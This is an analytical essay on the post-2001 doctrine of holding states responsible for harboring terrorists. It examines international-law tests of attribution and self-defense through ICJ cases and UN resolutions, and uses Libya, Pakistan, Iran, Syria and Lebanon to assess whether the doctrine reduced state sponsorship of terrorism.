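Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a host is sponsoring militants or honestly failing to stop them. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent*, by Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues, explains that sponsors have an incentive to look weak if governments punish sponsors but help hosts that are merely weak. The paper uses Pakistan as an example and finds evidence both ways. Thousands of Pakistani soldiers died fighting the Taliban, while intelligence reports accused the ISI of smuggling militants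 across the border.

The most useful way to tell whether a host is unable or unwilling to act is to compare its results on tasks of similar difficulty. A state that can find al Qaeda's planners in Karachi and Rawalpindi should have some success against Taliban leaders in Quetta. If its failures consistently benefit the groups it finds useful, lack of capacity is a poor excuse. Pakistani officials sometimes denied that there were havens and sometimes said the havens were beyond their reach. Both claims can be true of different places, but a host that switches from one to the other as evidence appears deserves less trust. Cooperation such as arrests and landing rights is also usually easier to count than the support a host continues in secret, so a tally of its cooperation will make it look more helpful than it is.

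The harboring argument fits such a host poorly because its fourth condition is refusal, and Pakistan never refused. It accepted all seven demands within a day and could point to real performance on most of them. Armitage had ruled out a grey area, but the United States accepted one for years because it needed Pakistan's help. Congress's rule on the Haqqanis was a more practical response, since it made some of the money conditional on action against them and still paid Pakistan for the rest of its cooperation. The conditional money, $300 million to $400 million a year, was too little to change Pakistan's policy.

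## Whether harboring makes a state legally responsible for an attack

Even if Admiral Mullen was right that the ISI supported the Haqqani attack on the American embassy in Kabul, a lawyer would have three separate questions to settle before deciding what the United States could do to Pakistan:

1. Does the attack count in law as Pakistan's own act?
2. Did Pakistan break a duty of its own by failing to stop the network?
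3. May the United States use force on Pakistani soil?

In his sentence of September 2001, Bush answered all three questions at once by treating the host as the attacker. International law treats them separately, so a host can be clearly in the wrong on the second question without being legally responsible for the attack itself. Lawyers call the first question one of attribution.

### When a private act becomes the state's

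A state is legally responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army and ministries, but not ordinarily for that of private people. The main exception covers people who act for the state without belonging to it. Under article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, drafted by the United Nations' International Law Commission, a private group's conduct is the state's if the group acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control, in carrying it out. The Commission, a body of jurists, adopted the articles on 3 August 2001, according to the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), less than six weeks before the September 11 attacks. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat article 8 as a statement of existing law.

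The hard question is how much control a state must have over an armed group to be responsible for its attacks. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to hold the United States responsible for killings, kidnappings and torture by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The Court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra force. A former contra leader testified that the CIA had chosen or approved the force's political leaders and general staff. The Court refused Nicaragua's request, holding that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in supplying the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations was not enough, because the contras could have committed such crimes without American control. Nicaragua would have had to prove that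 the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes took place.

The United States still lost the case. The Court held it responsible for its own conduct, which included arming the contras and giving them a CIA manual that advised "neutralizing" local judges and officials.

Thirteen years later, in 1999, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower standard in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only if the war in Bosnia was international. The appeals judges decided that a state is responsible for the acts of an organized armed group if it has "overall control" of the group, which means helping to plan or coordinate its military activity as well as paying and equipping it. Nobody has to show that the state ordered a particular crime. Jinks (2003), in *State Responsibility for the Acts of Private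 Armed Groups*, points out that both courts' tests still require a state to direct or control the group, so supporting or condoning it is not enough.

A state can also become responsible for a private act by adopting it afterward. On 4 November 1979, Iranian students stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. According to the ICJ's summary of the resulting case, the takeover would have been Iran's act only if the students had in fact been acting for the state, and the evidence did not show that. Once Ayatollah Khomeini, Iran's leader, approved the occupation and decided to prolong it, the students became agents of Iran, and holding the hostages became Iran's own act. Article 11 of the Commission's articles made this a general rule, under which a state must acknowledge and adopt the conduct as its own, not merely approve of it.

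The Taliban do not seem to meet any of these tests. As far as anyone has shown, they neither directed the September 11 attacks nor adopted them afterward.

### The host's own duty

Harboring matters more to the second question. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The World Court never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships, because a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Albania had to pay damages for failing to give that warning.

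The United Nations General Assembly applied the same idea to armed groups in a 1970 declaration, which forbids states to "organize, assist, foment, finance, incite or tolerate" armed activities aimed at overthrowing another state's government. The ICJ relied on that declaration in *Nicaragua*. Because the declaration forbids tolerating these activities as well as financing them, a host can break the law without giving a group anything. Iran broke the law this way when it did nothing to protect the US embassy in Tehran during the takeover, though it had the means. The Court held Iran responsible for that failure even though the students who seized the embassy were not yet acting for the state.

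The best-known modern ruling on prevention applied a treaty, the Genocide Convention, to a state that was not the host. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces captured Srebrenica and killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men. Bosnia sued Serbia, which had financed those forces and paid some of their officers. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) explains that the killings were not Serbia's act. Serbia's complicity was not proved either, because it was not clear that Belgrade knew of the decision to kill the men when the Bosnian Serbs made it. But Serbia's leaders must have known there was a serious risk of genocide, they had more influence over the killers than any other government, and they did nothing. The Court found, by 12 votes to 3, that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide.

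The Court described this as a duty of conduct, not of result. A state must use the means reasonably available to it, and it does not break the duty merely because it fails. This is close to knowledge and capacity, the second and third of the five conditions of the harboring argument. The general duty about armed groups seems to work similarly. The Court rejected Uganda's claim that Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels. The rebels operated in remote mountains where the central government had hardly any presence, and the Court found that its inaction there did not amount to toleration.

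The penalty for breaking the duty can be small. Bosnia got a declaration that Serbia had broken the law by failing to prevent the massacre, but no compensation for that failure, because the Court could not be sure enough that Serbian efforts would have stopped the massacre. A victim of terrorism would face the same problem whenever the group could have planned its attack somewhere else.

### When the victim may use force

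Travalio and Altenburg accept that a breach of this duty does not by itself permit an attack on the host. If it did, they write, Bush's statement about those who harbor terrorists would have been fully justified. A wronged state may take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade agreement, but under the Commission's articles these may not involve force. The Court was similarly strict in the Corfu Channel case. After the explosions, the British navy swept the channel without Albania's consent to collect mines as evidence. The Court held that this violated Albania's sovereignty, and it rejected Britain's supposed right to intervene, calling it "the manifestation of a policy of force".

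The United Nations Charter bans force between states unless the Security Council authorizes it or a state is defending itself under article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the attack. In *Nicaragua*, the Court held that a state commits an armed attack if it sends armed bands across a border to do what an army would do, on a similar scale. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is unlawful but is not an armed attack. The United States therefore could not justify its operations against Nicaragua by pointing to weapons that Nicaragua had allegedly sent to rebels in El Salvador. A government that only lets a group use its land seems even further from committing an armed attack.

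Travalio and Altenburg conclude that, under these rulings, a victim state may strike terrorists inside a host country only if the terrorists' attack is attributable to the host. On that view, if a group that no state controls kills thousands of people, and its host neither acts against it nor consents to a foreign operation, the victim has to persuade the Security Council to act, and any of the five permanent members can veto the decision.

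### The Security Council and the war in Afghanistan

The UN Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1368 on 12 September 2001. The United Nations' *Security Council Condemns, ‘in Strongest Terms’, Terrorist Attacks on United States* (2001) gives the full text. The Council recognized the right of self-defense in the preamble, then warned that those responsible for "aiding, supporting or harbouring" the perpetrators would be "held accountable". The American delegate, James Cunningham, repeated President Bush's promise to make no distinction between terrorists and those who harbor them.

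The wording is ambiguous. The Council called the events "terrorist attacks" and a threat to international peace, but did not use the Charter's term, "armed attack", which it had used when Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. "Held accountable" could mean that a host is responsible for the attack itself or only for its own failure to act.

On 28 September the Council went further in *Security Council Resolution 1373 (2001)*, which bound every member of the United Nations. Each state had to deny terrorists safe haven, give them no support, "active or passive", and stop them from using its territory against other states. States also had to control their borders, and the Council urged them to share information about terrorists' movements. This made the second question much easier to answer, because a state that harbored terrorists after that date was breaking a binding order. In the preamble the Council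 again affirmed the right of self-defense, but it did not authorize any state to use force against a host.

The United States did not ask for such authority. On 7 October its ambassador, John Negroponte, informed the Council that the bombing had begun. His letter, the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative* (2001), claimed self-defense under article 51. It said that the Taliban supported al Qaeda and had refused to change their policy, and that the attacks had been "made possible by the decision of the Taliban regime" to let al Qaeda use the territory they controlled. Negroponte did not claim that the Taliban had ordered the attacks or known of the plan. Yet he listed Taliban military installations among the targets, so the United States was using force against the Taliban as well as al Qaeda. He also wrote that there was "still much we do not know",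 and that self-defense might require action against "other organizations and other States".

Most governments reacted favorably, though Iraq and Iran condemned the bombing. In the United Nations' *Press Statement on Terrorist Threats by Security Council President* (2001), Richard Ryan of Ireland reported that Council members had noted the American and British letters and were "appreciative" of the two countries' presentation. RFE/RL (2001) described this as acceptance of the American justification. NATO had already invoked its mutual defense clause, after deciding that the attack had come from abroad, and the Organization of American States had invoked a similar treaty. Canada cited the NATO decision when it reported its own measures to the Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 24 October 2001 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* Kyrgyzstan's foreign ministry supported the operation, citing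 the Council's two resolutions, according to the summary of the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 October 2001 from the Permanent Representative of Kyrgyzstan* (2001).

Secretary-General Kofi Annan had supported the American claim of self-defense, but he told reporters that the line about other states had caused "some anxiety among the membership", Dawn reported. American officials told him they were only keeping their options open.

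### Did harboring become enough?

Jinks argues that the response to the September 11 attacks may have changed the law of attribution. The United States relied on the fact that the Taliban had harbored and supported al Qaeda. It did not try to show that the group had acted on the Taliban's behalf or that the Taliban had played a direct part in the plot. The Security Council, NATO and the Organization of American States then endorsed the American position, openly or tacitly. The Council had not affirmed a right of self-defense in 1998, when the United States claimed one to justify its missile strikes. Jinks infers that "harbor or support" was replacing control as the test for attribution, at least for terrorism.

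One reply is that the war in Afghanistan, fought against a largely unrecognized regime that had defied the UN Security Council, was a single, unusual case and did not establish a settled practice. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ explained that changing customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do, requires a settled practice. The states following it must also believe that the law requires or allows what they are doing, and a political statement about why a government intervened does not show that belief.

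Another reply is that other states endorsed self-defense but not attribution. Neither of the Council's September 2001 resolutions names the Taliban. In November, the Council condemned the Taliban in resolution 1378 for letting al Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base and for giving bin Laden a safe haven. Those acts breached the Taliban's own duties, but the Council did not attribute the September 11 attacks to them.

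A weakness of this second reply is that the United States fought the Taliban as well as al Qaeda. It destroyed the Taliban's government, and few states protested. If the attack was al Qaeda's alone, it is not obvious why self-defense should reach the Taliban's army. Jinks quotes the lawyer Michael Byers, who thought the United States had to implicate the Taliban because many lawyers did not regard a terrorist attack as an "armed attack" that could justify force against a sovereign state. A defender of the reply might say that Taliban troops were protecting al Qaeda, so nobody could reach the camps without defeating them. That would justify much of the fighting, though probably not the decision to replace the government.

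The International Court of Justice has since kept the old test of attribution. In *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), Uganda argued that it had invaded the Congo in self-defense, after raids by a rebel group based there. The Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government had been involved in the raids, directly or indirectly, and held that they were not attributable to it. Uganda therefore had no right of self-defense against the Congo. The Court added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometers from the border would not seem proportionate to the raids, and that Uganda had not reported them to the Security Council at the time.

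Uganda's case is weak evidence about harboring because Uganda failed to prove that the Congolese government had helped the rebels at all. The Srebrenica case is better evidence. Serbia had done much more for the Bosnian Serbs than the Taliban could do for al Qaeda, and the ICJ (2007) still refused to treat their acts as Serbia's. The court held that a group can be equated with a state's organs only if it is in "complete dependence" on the state and is merely its instrument. Otherwise, the state must have given instructions for, or had effective control over, each operation in which the crimes took place. The judges also rejected the *Tadić* test of "overall control" for this purpose. They reasoned that it might be a sensible way to decide whether a war is international, but that it would make states responsible for conduct that was not their own.

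Jinks thought the law was probably changing, but he considered the change a mistake. A harboring rule would have made the United States legally responsible for the contras' crimes, and perhaps for those its Northern Alliance allies committed in Afghanistan. For al Qaeda's acts alone, the responsible states might have included Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan, Sudan and the Philippines, several of which the United States needed as partners. The rule could even help terrorists, because if they were agents of a state, some could claim prisoner-of-war status, which would protect them from prosecution for lawful acts of combat. Jinks would rather have states agree on clearer duties not to support terrorism, and on the consequences of breaking them.

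The claim that harboring alone makes a state legally responsible for an attack seems to misstate the law. Few governments have repeated it in legal terms, and the Court's judgments of 2005 and 2007 weigh against it. The claim is more plausible as a description of what states will tolerate after a very large attack.

### The "unwilling or unable" claim

In 2005 the Court left open whether a state may defend itself against large attacks by irregular forces alone. The judges saw no need to decide this because Uganda had claimed self-defense against the Congo. A year earlier, in an advisory opinion on the barrier Israel was building in the West Bank, the Court had described article 51 as covering an attack by one state on another. Two judges in the Congo case, Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma, wrote separately that it would be unreasonable to deny a victim the right of self-defense just because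 no state was behind the attack.

Several governments now avoid attribution altogether. They claim that a victim state may use force against a group on foreign soil if the host state is unwilling or unable to stop it. In their view, the host's failure shows that force is necessary, because nobody else will end the threat, but it does not make the host the attacker. Supporters find a precedent in the old law of neutrality, which let a country at war act against enemy troops in a neutral country that would not or could not remove them. They also cite the *Caroline*, a steamboat that carried supplies to rebels in Canada. British forces crossed into New York State in 1837 and burned it.

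The "unwilling or unable" claim allows less than the harboring doctrine does. Force should be directed at the group, and the host's army and government should be safe as long as they don't interfere. But the claim covers more hosts, because it allows foreign strikes on a state's territory when its government cannot stop the group. Under the full harboring argument, that inability is a good defense.

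The victim also decides whether the host has failed. To limit that judgment, Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, has proposed that the victim seek the host's consent, ask the host to deal with the group itself, give it reasonable time to do so, and assess its capacity fairly. These steps would roughly restore the third and fourth conditions of the harboring argument, capacity and refusal. But no state is bound to follow them, and a government that expects the host to warn the group has a reason not to ask the host first.

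The United States used the "unwilling or unable" formula in a letter to the Security Council in 2014, when it began bombing Islamic State in Syria. Australia, Canada and Turkey used similar wording the next year, and Britain and Israel also accept the idea. Germany and Belgium justified joining the campaign on the narrower ground that the Syrian government had lost effective control of the territory Islamic State held. Outsiders can check a loss of control more easily than a government's willingness.

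Syria, Cuba and Venezuela objected. Brazil holds that only an attack by a state, or one attributable to a state, permits self-defense. Mexico convened an informal meeting of Council members in February 2021 because it worried that letters under article 51 were stretching the meaning of the Charter with little debate. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, opposes any reinterpretation of article 51. Most governments have taken no clear position. Supporters tend to count this silence as acceptance, which is doubtful, since a government may have many reasons to stay out of a dispute about another country's war.

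The claim was still unsettled in 2025 and 2026. States kept using force in ways that presuppose something like it, as India did in Pakistan and Pakistan did in Afghanistan. But after Israel bombed Hamas leaders in Qatar in September 2025, all fifteen members of the Security Council, including the United States, condemned the strike and expressed support for Qatar's sovereignty. Their reaction was partly specific to Qatar, which was mediating in the Gaza war at the time. Still, it suggests that even the United States, which accepts the harboring doctrine, does not think sheltering members of an armed group is enough to make a country a lawful target.

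### An invented case

Suppose an armed group has a camp near a country's border. The government knows about the camp but gives the group no aid. The army could close the camp within a week, but the interior minister finds the group useful against a rival party. The neighboring government writes twice asking it to act and gets no answer. The group then crosses the border and kills 300 people at a railway station.

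The attack is not the host state's act, because the host gave the group no instructions and had neither effective nor overall control of it. This is true even if a minister publicly praises the attackers. But if the group brings hostages back and the government decides to keep them, their detention from then on is the government's own act, as it was in the Tehran hostage crisis.

The host has clearly broken its own duty, because it knew about the camp, had the means to close it and did nothing. The neighbor can suspend agreements with the host and demand that it close the camp. To get compensation, the neighbor would probably have to show that closing the camp would have prevented the attack. That may be easier to show here than in the Srebrenica case if the attackers trained at the camp and set out from it.

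Lawyers would disagree about the use of force. Those who follow the older rulings would tell the neighbor to go to the Security Council. Those who accept the "unwilling or unable" test would let the neighbor bomb the camp, since two unanswered letters are good evidence of unwillingness. The neighbor could lawfully attack the government in the capital only under the principle of 2001.

Now change one fact, so that the army attacked the camp twice and lost.

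| Question | The host could have closed the camp | The host tried and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Is the attack the host's own act? | No, unless harboring is enough | No |
| Did the host break its own duty? | Yes | No, if it made a reasonable effort |
| Force under the older rulings? | No | No |
| Force under "unwilling or unable"? | Yes, against the camp | Yes, against the camp |
| Force under the principle of 2001? | Yes, against the host too | Unclear, because the principle has no test of capacity |

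In the second version, the host has done nothing wrong, but its neighbor may still bomb its territory. The host could instead consent to an attack on the camp, and the neighbor would then not need to claim self-defense. This is probably the best outcome for both governments if the host's government can survive the anger at home.

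## Whether the doctrine reduced state support for terrorism

The Taliban defied the harboring doctrine and Pakistan obeyed part of it, but Bush had addressed every government in the world, so a fair test has to include other states. Success could mean that fewer states supported armed groups, that each supporter gave less, or that hosts surrendered more wanted people. A state can improve on one measure but not another. Pakistan arrested al Qaeda's planners while the Afghan Taliban kept their sanctuary there, so counting only arrests would make the doctrine look more successful than it was.

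### Why the effect is hard to measure

Governments hide their support for armed groups, and deliberate inaction is even harder to detect. Brookings (2016) compares Yemen with Jordan. Terrorist cells operated in both countries, but Jordan was fighting them fiercely, while Yemen's inaction looked deliberate. A count of states with terrorists on their soil would include both without showing this difference. The American list of state sponsors is of little help because it shows only whether a country is listed, not how much support it gives.

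The number of wanted people a state arrests or hands over is easier to count, but it depends on how many are in the country. Many al Qaeda members fled to Pakistan when the Taliban fell, so Pakistan's arrests rose partly because there were more people to arrest. Deterrence is harder to observe because, when it works, a government never takes a terrorist group in.

The doctrine's effect is also hard to separate from that of other events. The Soviet Union had armed several of the main sponsors, including Syria, and its collapse in 1991 left them poorer and more cautious a decade before Bush announced the doctrine. After the September 11 attacks, the Security Council ordered every state to deny terrorists safe haven, police and intelligence agencies began to share much more information, and American troops arrived in Afghanistan and then Iraq. A government that stopped supporting a terrorist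 group in 2002 might have been responding to any of these changes.

### What the datasets can show

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research group that tracks armed conflicts, has data on outside support for the warring parties. In *UCDP External Support Dataset (ESD)*, Meier, Karlén and colleagues record whether each active party to a conflict had outside support, what kind it was and who gave it, for every year from 1975 to 2017. That covers 27 years up to 2001 and 16 afterward. Simply comparing the totals for the two periods would mislead, because the data include support for governments as well as rebels, and support from the United States as well as from its enemies. For example, American weapons for Syrian rebels in the 2010s would raise the total without showing whether the doctrine had deterred anyone.

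Datasets on armed groups have also tended to include only groups already fighting a serious civil war. Rubin and Malone (2026), in *Foreign Sponsorship of Armed Groups and Civil War*, point out that this biases any study of how groups get that far. It could also hide the doctrine's successes. If an American threat frightened a government out of sheltering a small group, and the group then fell apart, it would never enter the data.

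Belgin San-Akca, a political scientist at Koç University in Istanbul, built a dataset that separates support states give rebels deliberately from support rebels obtain without a state's decision to help. San-Akca's *States in Disguise* uses data on 455 groups. The coding drew on thousands of sources and about 10,000 observations, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. Insight Turkey's review of the book reports 355 cases of deliberate support and 342 of the other kind between 1945 and 2010. Nearly half the cases therefore involved no deliberate decision to help, and threatening the government is much less likely to stop such support.

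San-Akca finds that states tend to back rebels when they face threats at home and abroad at the same time. If so, threatening a sponsor could backfire by adding to the external pressure that made the rebels attractive. Her data could in principle help test this for the years after 2001, but only up to 2010. An earlier study, *Rivalry and state support of non-state armed groups (NAGs), 1946-2001* (Maoz and San-Akca 2012), examines when states arm groups that attack their rivals, but its coverage ends in 2001, the year the doctrine began. *Turning off the Taps* (Karlén 2019) presented the first large statistical study of why sponsors end their support.

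Long-run trends do not show whether the doctrine reduced state support for terrorism. *State-Sponsored Terrorism* (2014) divides the history into a peak in the 1970s and 1980s, an intermediate phase from 1990 to 2001 and a low phase since then, with declines in both the number of sponsors and the intensity of their support. The low phase began at the same time as the doctrine, but support had already been declining for more than ten years, and the record would look much the same if that earlier decline had simply continued.

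Grauer and Tierney (2018) found in *The Arsenal Of Insurrection* that the chance of rebels in general getting foreign aid rose over two centuries from about one in five to about four in five. They attribute the rise to great-power competition, the spread of national self-determination as an idea, and globalization. The two findings are compatible, because a government can stop supporting airline bombers and still arm insurgents across its border. Together they suggest that the doctrine, if it worked at all, reduced support for the kind of terrorism that frightened Washington but did little about proxy warfare in general.

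### Can threats work on a weak host?

Case studies examine more directly why threats against host states succeed or fail. Pearlman and Atzili base their claim that threats fail against weak hosts on seventy years of Israeli pressure on Egypt, Jordan, Syria, Lebanon and the Palestinian Authority and, more briefly, on India's pressure on Pakistan and Turkey's on Syria, Iraq and Iran. They judge a host's strength by the competence of its institutions, its legitimacy at home and its control of territory, according to a review in South Asian Voices, an online magazine.

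Pearlman and Atzili's main cases include Syria, and Egypt before and after 1956. A post about their book, Page 99 Test's *Wendy Pearlman and Boaz Atzili's "Triadic Coercion"* (2019), describes how a weak Baath Party regime in Damascus backed Palestinian guerrillas in the 1960s. Hafez al-Assad took power in 1970 and built a far stronger state, and from 1974 Syria's own front with Israel was mostly quiet. But Assad kept helping groups that attacked Israel from Lebanon, so a strong host can control where the violence comes from without giving it up.

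The clearest failure is Lebanon in 2006. After Hezbollah seized two Israeli soldiers in a border raid, Israel bombed Lebanon and demanded that its government take responsibility. When a minister asked whether the Lebanese government could stop Hezbollah even if it wanted to, the Israeli chief of staff, Dan Halutz, reportedly answered that this was "not my business". Hezbollah's attacks had killed about four Israelis a year since 2000. The war killed 165, as many as would have died in about forty years at the earlier rate. Pearlman and Atzili found no sign that anyone in the Israeli government had made that calculation. They attribute the decision to strategic culture, meaning that Israeli leaders were convinced they should strike host states whatever the results.

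The border then stayed mostly quiet until October 2023. This is a fair objection to the forty-year sum, which assumes that the earlier rate would have continued. It weakens the main argument less, because Hezbollah itself had suffered in the war and had reasons to be careful, while the Lebanese government did not disarm it.

A better reason to doubt how far the theory extends is that most of the evidence comes from one coercer and its immediate neighbors, in a conflict where the armed groups had wide popular sympathy. Strength is also hard to judge without looking at the outcome. South Asian Voices counts Bhutan as a strong host because its army drove out insurgents who had been attacking India in December 2003. But this was the army's first military operation in 140 years, and a few years earlier nobody could have been sure it would succeed. The magazine also treats Pakistan as strong under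 the dictator General Zia in the 1980s, whereas Pearlman and Atzili attribute India's failure in 2001 to Pakistani weakness, even though Pakistan's ruler then was also a general and had just reversed its official policy on Afghanistan within days.

Fraiman (2010), in *Not in your backyard*, objects that weak states can often act against militants when they want to. Jordan expelled Palestinian fighters in the early 1970s with limited resources, and Pakistan surprised many observers with its offensive against militants in the Swat valley. In her view, inaction more often comes from a lack of will than from weakness. *Re-conceptualizing triangular coercion in International Relations* (2023) suggests that such coercion requires the threatened party to have leverage over the real target. In 1938 Hitler could use Britain and France to coerce Czechoslovakia because the Czechs were vulnerable to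 pressure from them, while Lebanon in the 1990s had no such leverage over Hezbollah.

Leverage seems the most useful of these ideas because it explains how Sudan could expel bin Laden without being a strong state. Regime strength matters most when the group has local roots and weapons, as Hezbollah does, and Pearlman and Atzili's warning holds up well in those cases.

### Libya from the 1986 bombing to the Lockerbie trial

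Defenders of the doctrine cite Libya as its great success. In a 2004 election debate, Bush said Libya was dismantling its weapons because it understood that "America and others will enforce" his doctrine. In *Who “Won” Libya?*, Jentleson and Whytock follow the American effort through three phases, and most of that effort took place before the doctrine existed.

Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler from 1969, backed a wide range of armed groups. In January 1986 President Reagan considered sanctions alone, sanctions with limited strikes, or sanctions followed by strikes two weeks later. He began with sanctions because he wanted a sustained program that the European allies would join, according to the Wilson Center's *Reagan, Rogue States, and the Problem of Terrorism*. On 5 April a bomb at a Berlin discothèque killed three people, two of them American soldiers. Ten days later American aircraft struck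 terrorist camps, military sites and Qaddafi's family compound in Libya.

Early counts showed a drop in terrorist attacks around the time of Reagan's 1986 raid on Libya. *Terror attacks from M.E. drop sharply*, a 1987 newspaper report, says attacks by Middle Eastern groups in Western Europe fell from 74 to 39, mostly after the raid. In a separate Aberdeen University count, attacks outside the Middle East fell from 83 to 48, and the state-sponsored share fell from about 25 to 20 percent. If those shares apply to the same attacks, sponsored attacks fell from about 21 to 10 and unsponsored ones from about 62 to 38. Most of the drop would then be in unsponsored attacks, which a raid on a state sponsor does not easily explain. European governments had also expelled Libyan diplomats and tightened security in 1986.

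Collins found in *Dissuading State Support of Terrorism* that Libyan-backed attacks became less frequent after the 1986 raid but killed many more people. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people aboard and 11 on the ground. Nine months later another bomb killed about 170 people on a French airliner over Niger. Whether the raid appears to have succeeded therefore depends on whether one counts attacks or deaths.

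Jentleson and Whytock blame the failure on a mismatch between aims and means. Reagan officially wanted Libya to change its policy, but his administration was also trying to bring Qaddafi down, so Qaddafi had little reason to think concessions would save him. U.S. allies gave limited help. As the United States stopped buying Libyan oil, Italy's share of Libya's oil exports rose from 19 percent in 1980 to 33 percent in 1987. The raid even strengthened Qaddafi against his rivals at home.

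The next phase was more successful. In November 1991 the United States and Britain indicted two Libyan intelligence agents for the Lockerbie bombing. They demanded that Libya surrender the men, accept responsibility, disclose what it knew, pay compensation and end all support for terrorism. The demands were stiff, but Qaddafi could meet them and stay in power. When he refused, the Security Council banned flights and arms sales to Libya in 1992. In 1993 it froze Libyan funds abroad and restricted sales of oil equipment to the country.

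Libya's economy shrank by 30 percent in 1993, and inflation reached 50 percent the next year. The sanctions, low oil prices and Qaddafi's mismanagement all contributed to this damage. Qaddafi also faced coup attempts and an Islamist revolt in which about 600 people died between 1995 and 1998. The revolt gave him and the Americans a common enemy, and in 1998 Libya issued the first international arrest warrant for bin Laden. Collins concludes that Libya essentially dismantled its terrorist program after the UN sanctions, and that nobody linked it to any attack on Americans in the following decade.

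By then African and Arab governments wanted to lift the sanctions, so in August 1998 Britain and the United States offered a compromise in which the suspects would be tried in the Netherlands under Scottish law. Qaddafi suspected a trap, but UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan passed on an assurance that the trial would not "be used to undermine the Libyan regime", and the two suspects arrived in the Netherlands in April 1999. Libya also expelled Abu Nidal's Palestinian terrorist organization, closed training camps and extradited suspects to other Arab states. More than two years before Bush announced the doctrine, Libya had already done most of what it would have required on terrorism.

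### What fear of invasion added in 2003

Libya's weapons programs and compensation for the Lockerbie bombing were still unresolved. Libya accepted civil liability for the bombing in March 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, and in August it agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion. On 19 December, six days after American troops captured Saddam Hussein, it promised to give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programs and admit inspectors.

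The dates favor Bush's explanation, and so does Libya's behavior after 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the secret American talks with Libya under Clinton, argued that disarming the country had not required a war in Iraq, because Libya had offered in May 1999 to end its weapons programs. But that offer is poor evidence that Libya would have disarmed without the war, because over the next three years it ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges for enriching uranium and obtained a design for a nuclear bomb.

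But Libya had other reasons to make a deal over its weapons. Its oil industry relied on American technology and could not modernize under American sanctions. In September 2002 Bush reportedly agreed with the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that a weapons deal would lead to normal relations. In October 2003 searchers found centrifuge parts bound for Libya on a ship in the Italian port of Taranto, which made it pointless for Libya to deny having a nuclear program. The invasion of Iraq may also have reassured Qaddafi in one respect, since it left the United States with fewer troops to spare. Bush's deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, said that Saddam's capture had nothing to do with the deal.

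Jentleson and Whytock judge that force was a factor but probably not the most important one. That seems right for the weapons, but the doctrine deserves hardly any credit for any reduction in support for terrorism.

Throughout the talks, Libya asked for proof that the United States wanted it to change its policies, not its government. British officials took this worry seriously and pressed the White House to keep John Bolton, a senior official who favored regime change, off the negotiating team. In 2011, rebels supported by NATO air strikes overthrew and killed Qaddafi. The uprising was unrelated to Lockerbie, but a government considering a similar bargain today would have reason to ask how long a promise not to seek regime change would last.

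### Iran and Syria

In December 2002 the White House adopted a strategy against weapons of mass destruction that allowed pre-emptive force. Jentleson and Whytock report that a classified appendix named Libya, Iran, Syria and North Korea as its central focus. Libya, Iran and Syria, all long-standing sponsors of terrorism, thus faced much the same threat. Of the three, only Libya gave up the armed groups it sponsored, and it had mostly done so already.

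Iran cooperated at first. It opposed the Taliban and helped American diplomats form a new Afghan government in December 2001. A month later Bush put it in the "axis of evil". After the invasion of Iraq, Iran trained and armed Shia militias there, and the Pentagon later attributed more than 600 American deaths to them. Iran also kept arming Hezbollah and the Palestinian group Hamas, and in the 2010s it extended its help to the Houthis, a rebel movement in Yemen.

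Syria, now under Assad's son Bashar, gave the United States intelligence about al Qaeda after the September 11 attacks, but from 2003 it let foreign fighters cross its border to join the insurgency in Iraq. The United States imposed new sanctions in 2004 and raided a Syrian border village in 2008. Syria withdrew its army from Lebanon in 2005, but that followed mass protests over the murder of Rafik Hariri, a former Lebanese prime minister. Iranian weapons continued to reach Hezbollah through Syria until rebels overthrew Bashar in December 2024.

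Small Wars Journal describes armed groups as low-cost, low-risk tools with which Iran and Syria could resist Israel without provoking a direct response. The invasion of Iraq probably made these groups more valuable. Both governments had reason to fear that they were next, and an American army tied down by insurgents could not easily invade Syria or Iran. The threat therefore raised both the expected penalty for hosting the groups and the benefit of hosting them. Libya had no American army next door and had little use left for terrorists. It also had a specific deal on offer, while Iran and Syria faced open-ended demands from an administration in which some officials wanted to remove their governments.

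### New hosts and old ones

There is some evidence that the doctrine deterred new hosts, but it is weak. Since 2001, no government except the Taliban has given al Qaeda a haven as open as the one it had in Afghanistan, and any government considering it would surely remember what happened to the Taliban. But only Sudan and Afghanistan had taken bin Laden in during the previous decade, which is too few cases to estimate how many hosts there would have been without the doctrine. The September 11 attacks themselves also made governments much less willing to host al Qaeda. Iran is a partial exception. Several al Qaeda leaders went there after 2001, and though Iran detained some of them, American officials have long accused it of sheltering the group, which Iran denies. Deterrence could not apply to many of al Qaeda's other havens, because they were in parts of Yemen, Somalia and Syria that no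 government controlled.

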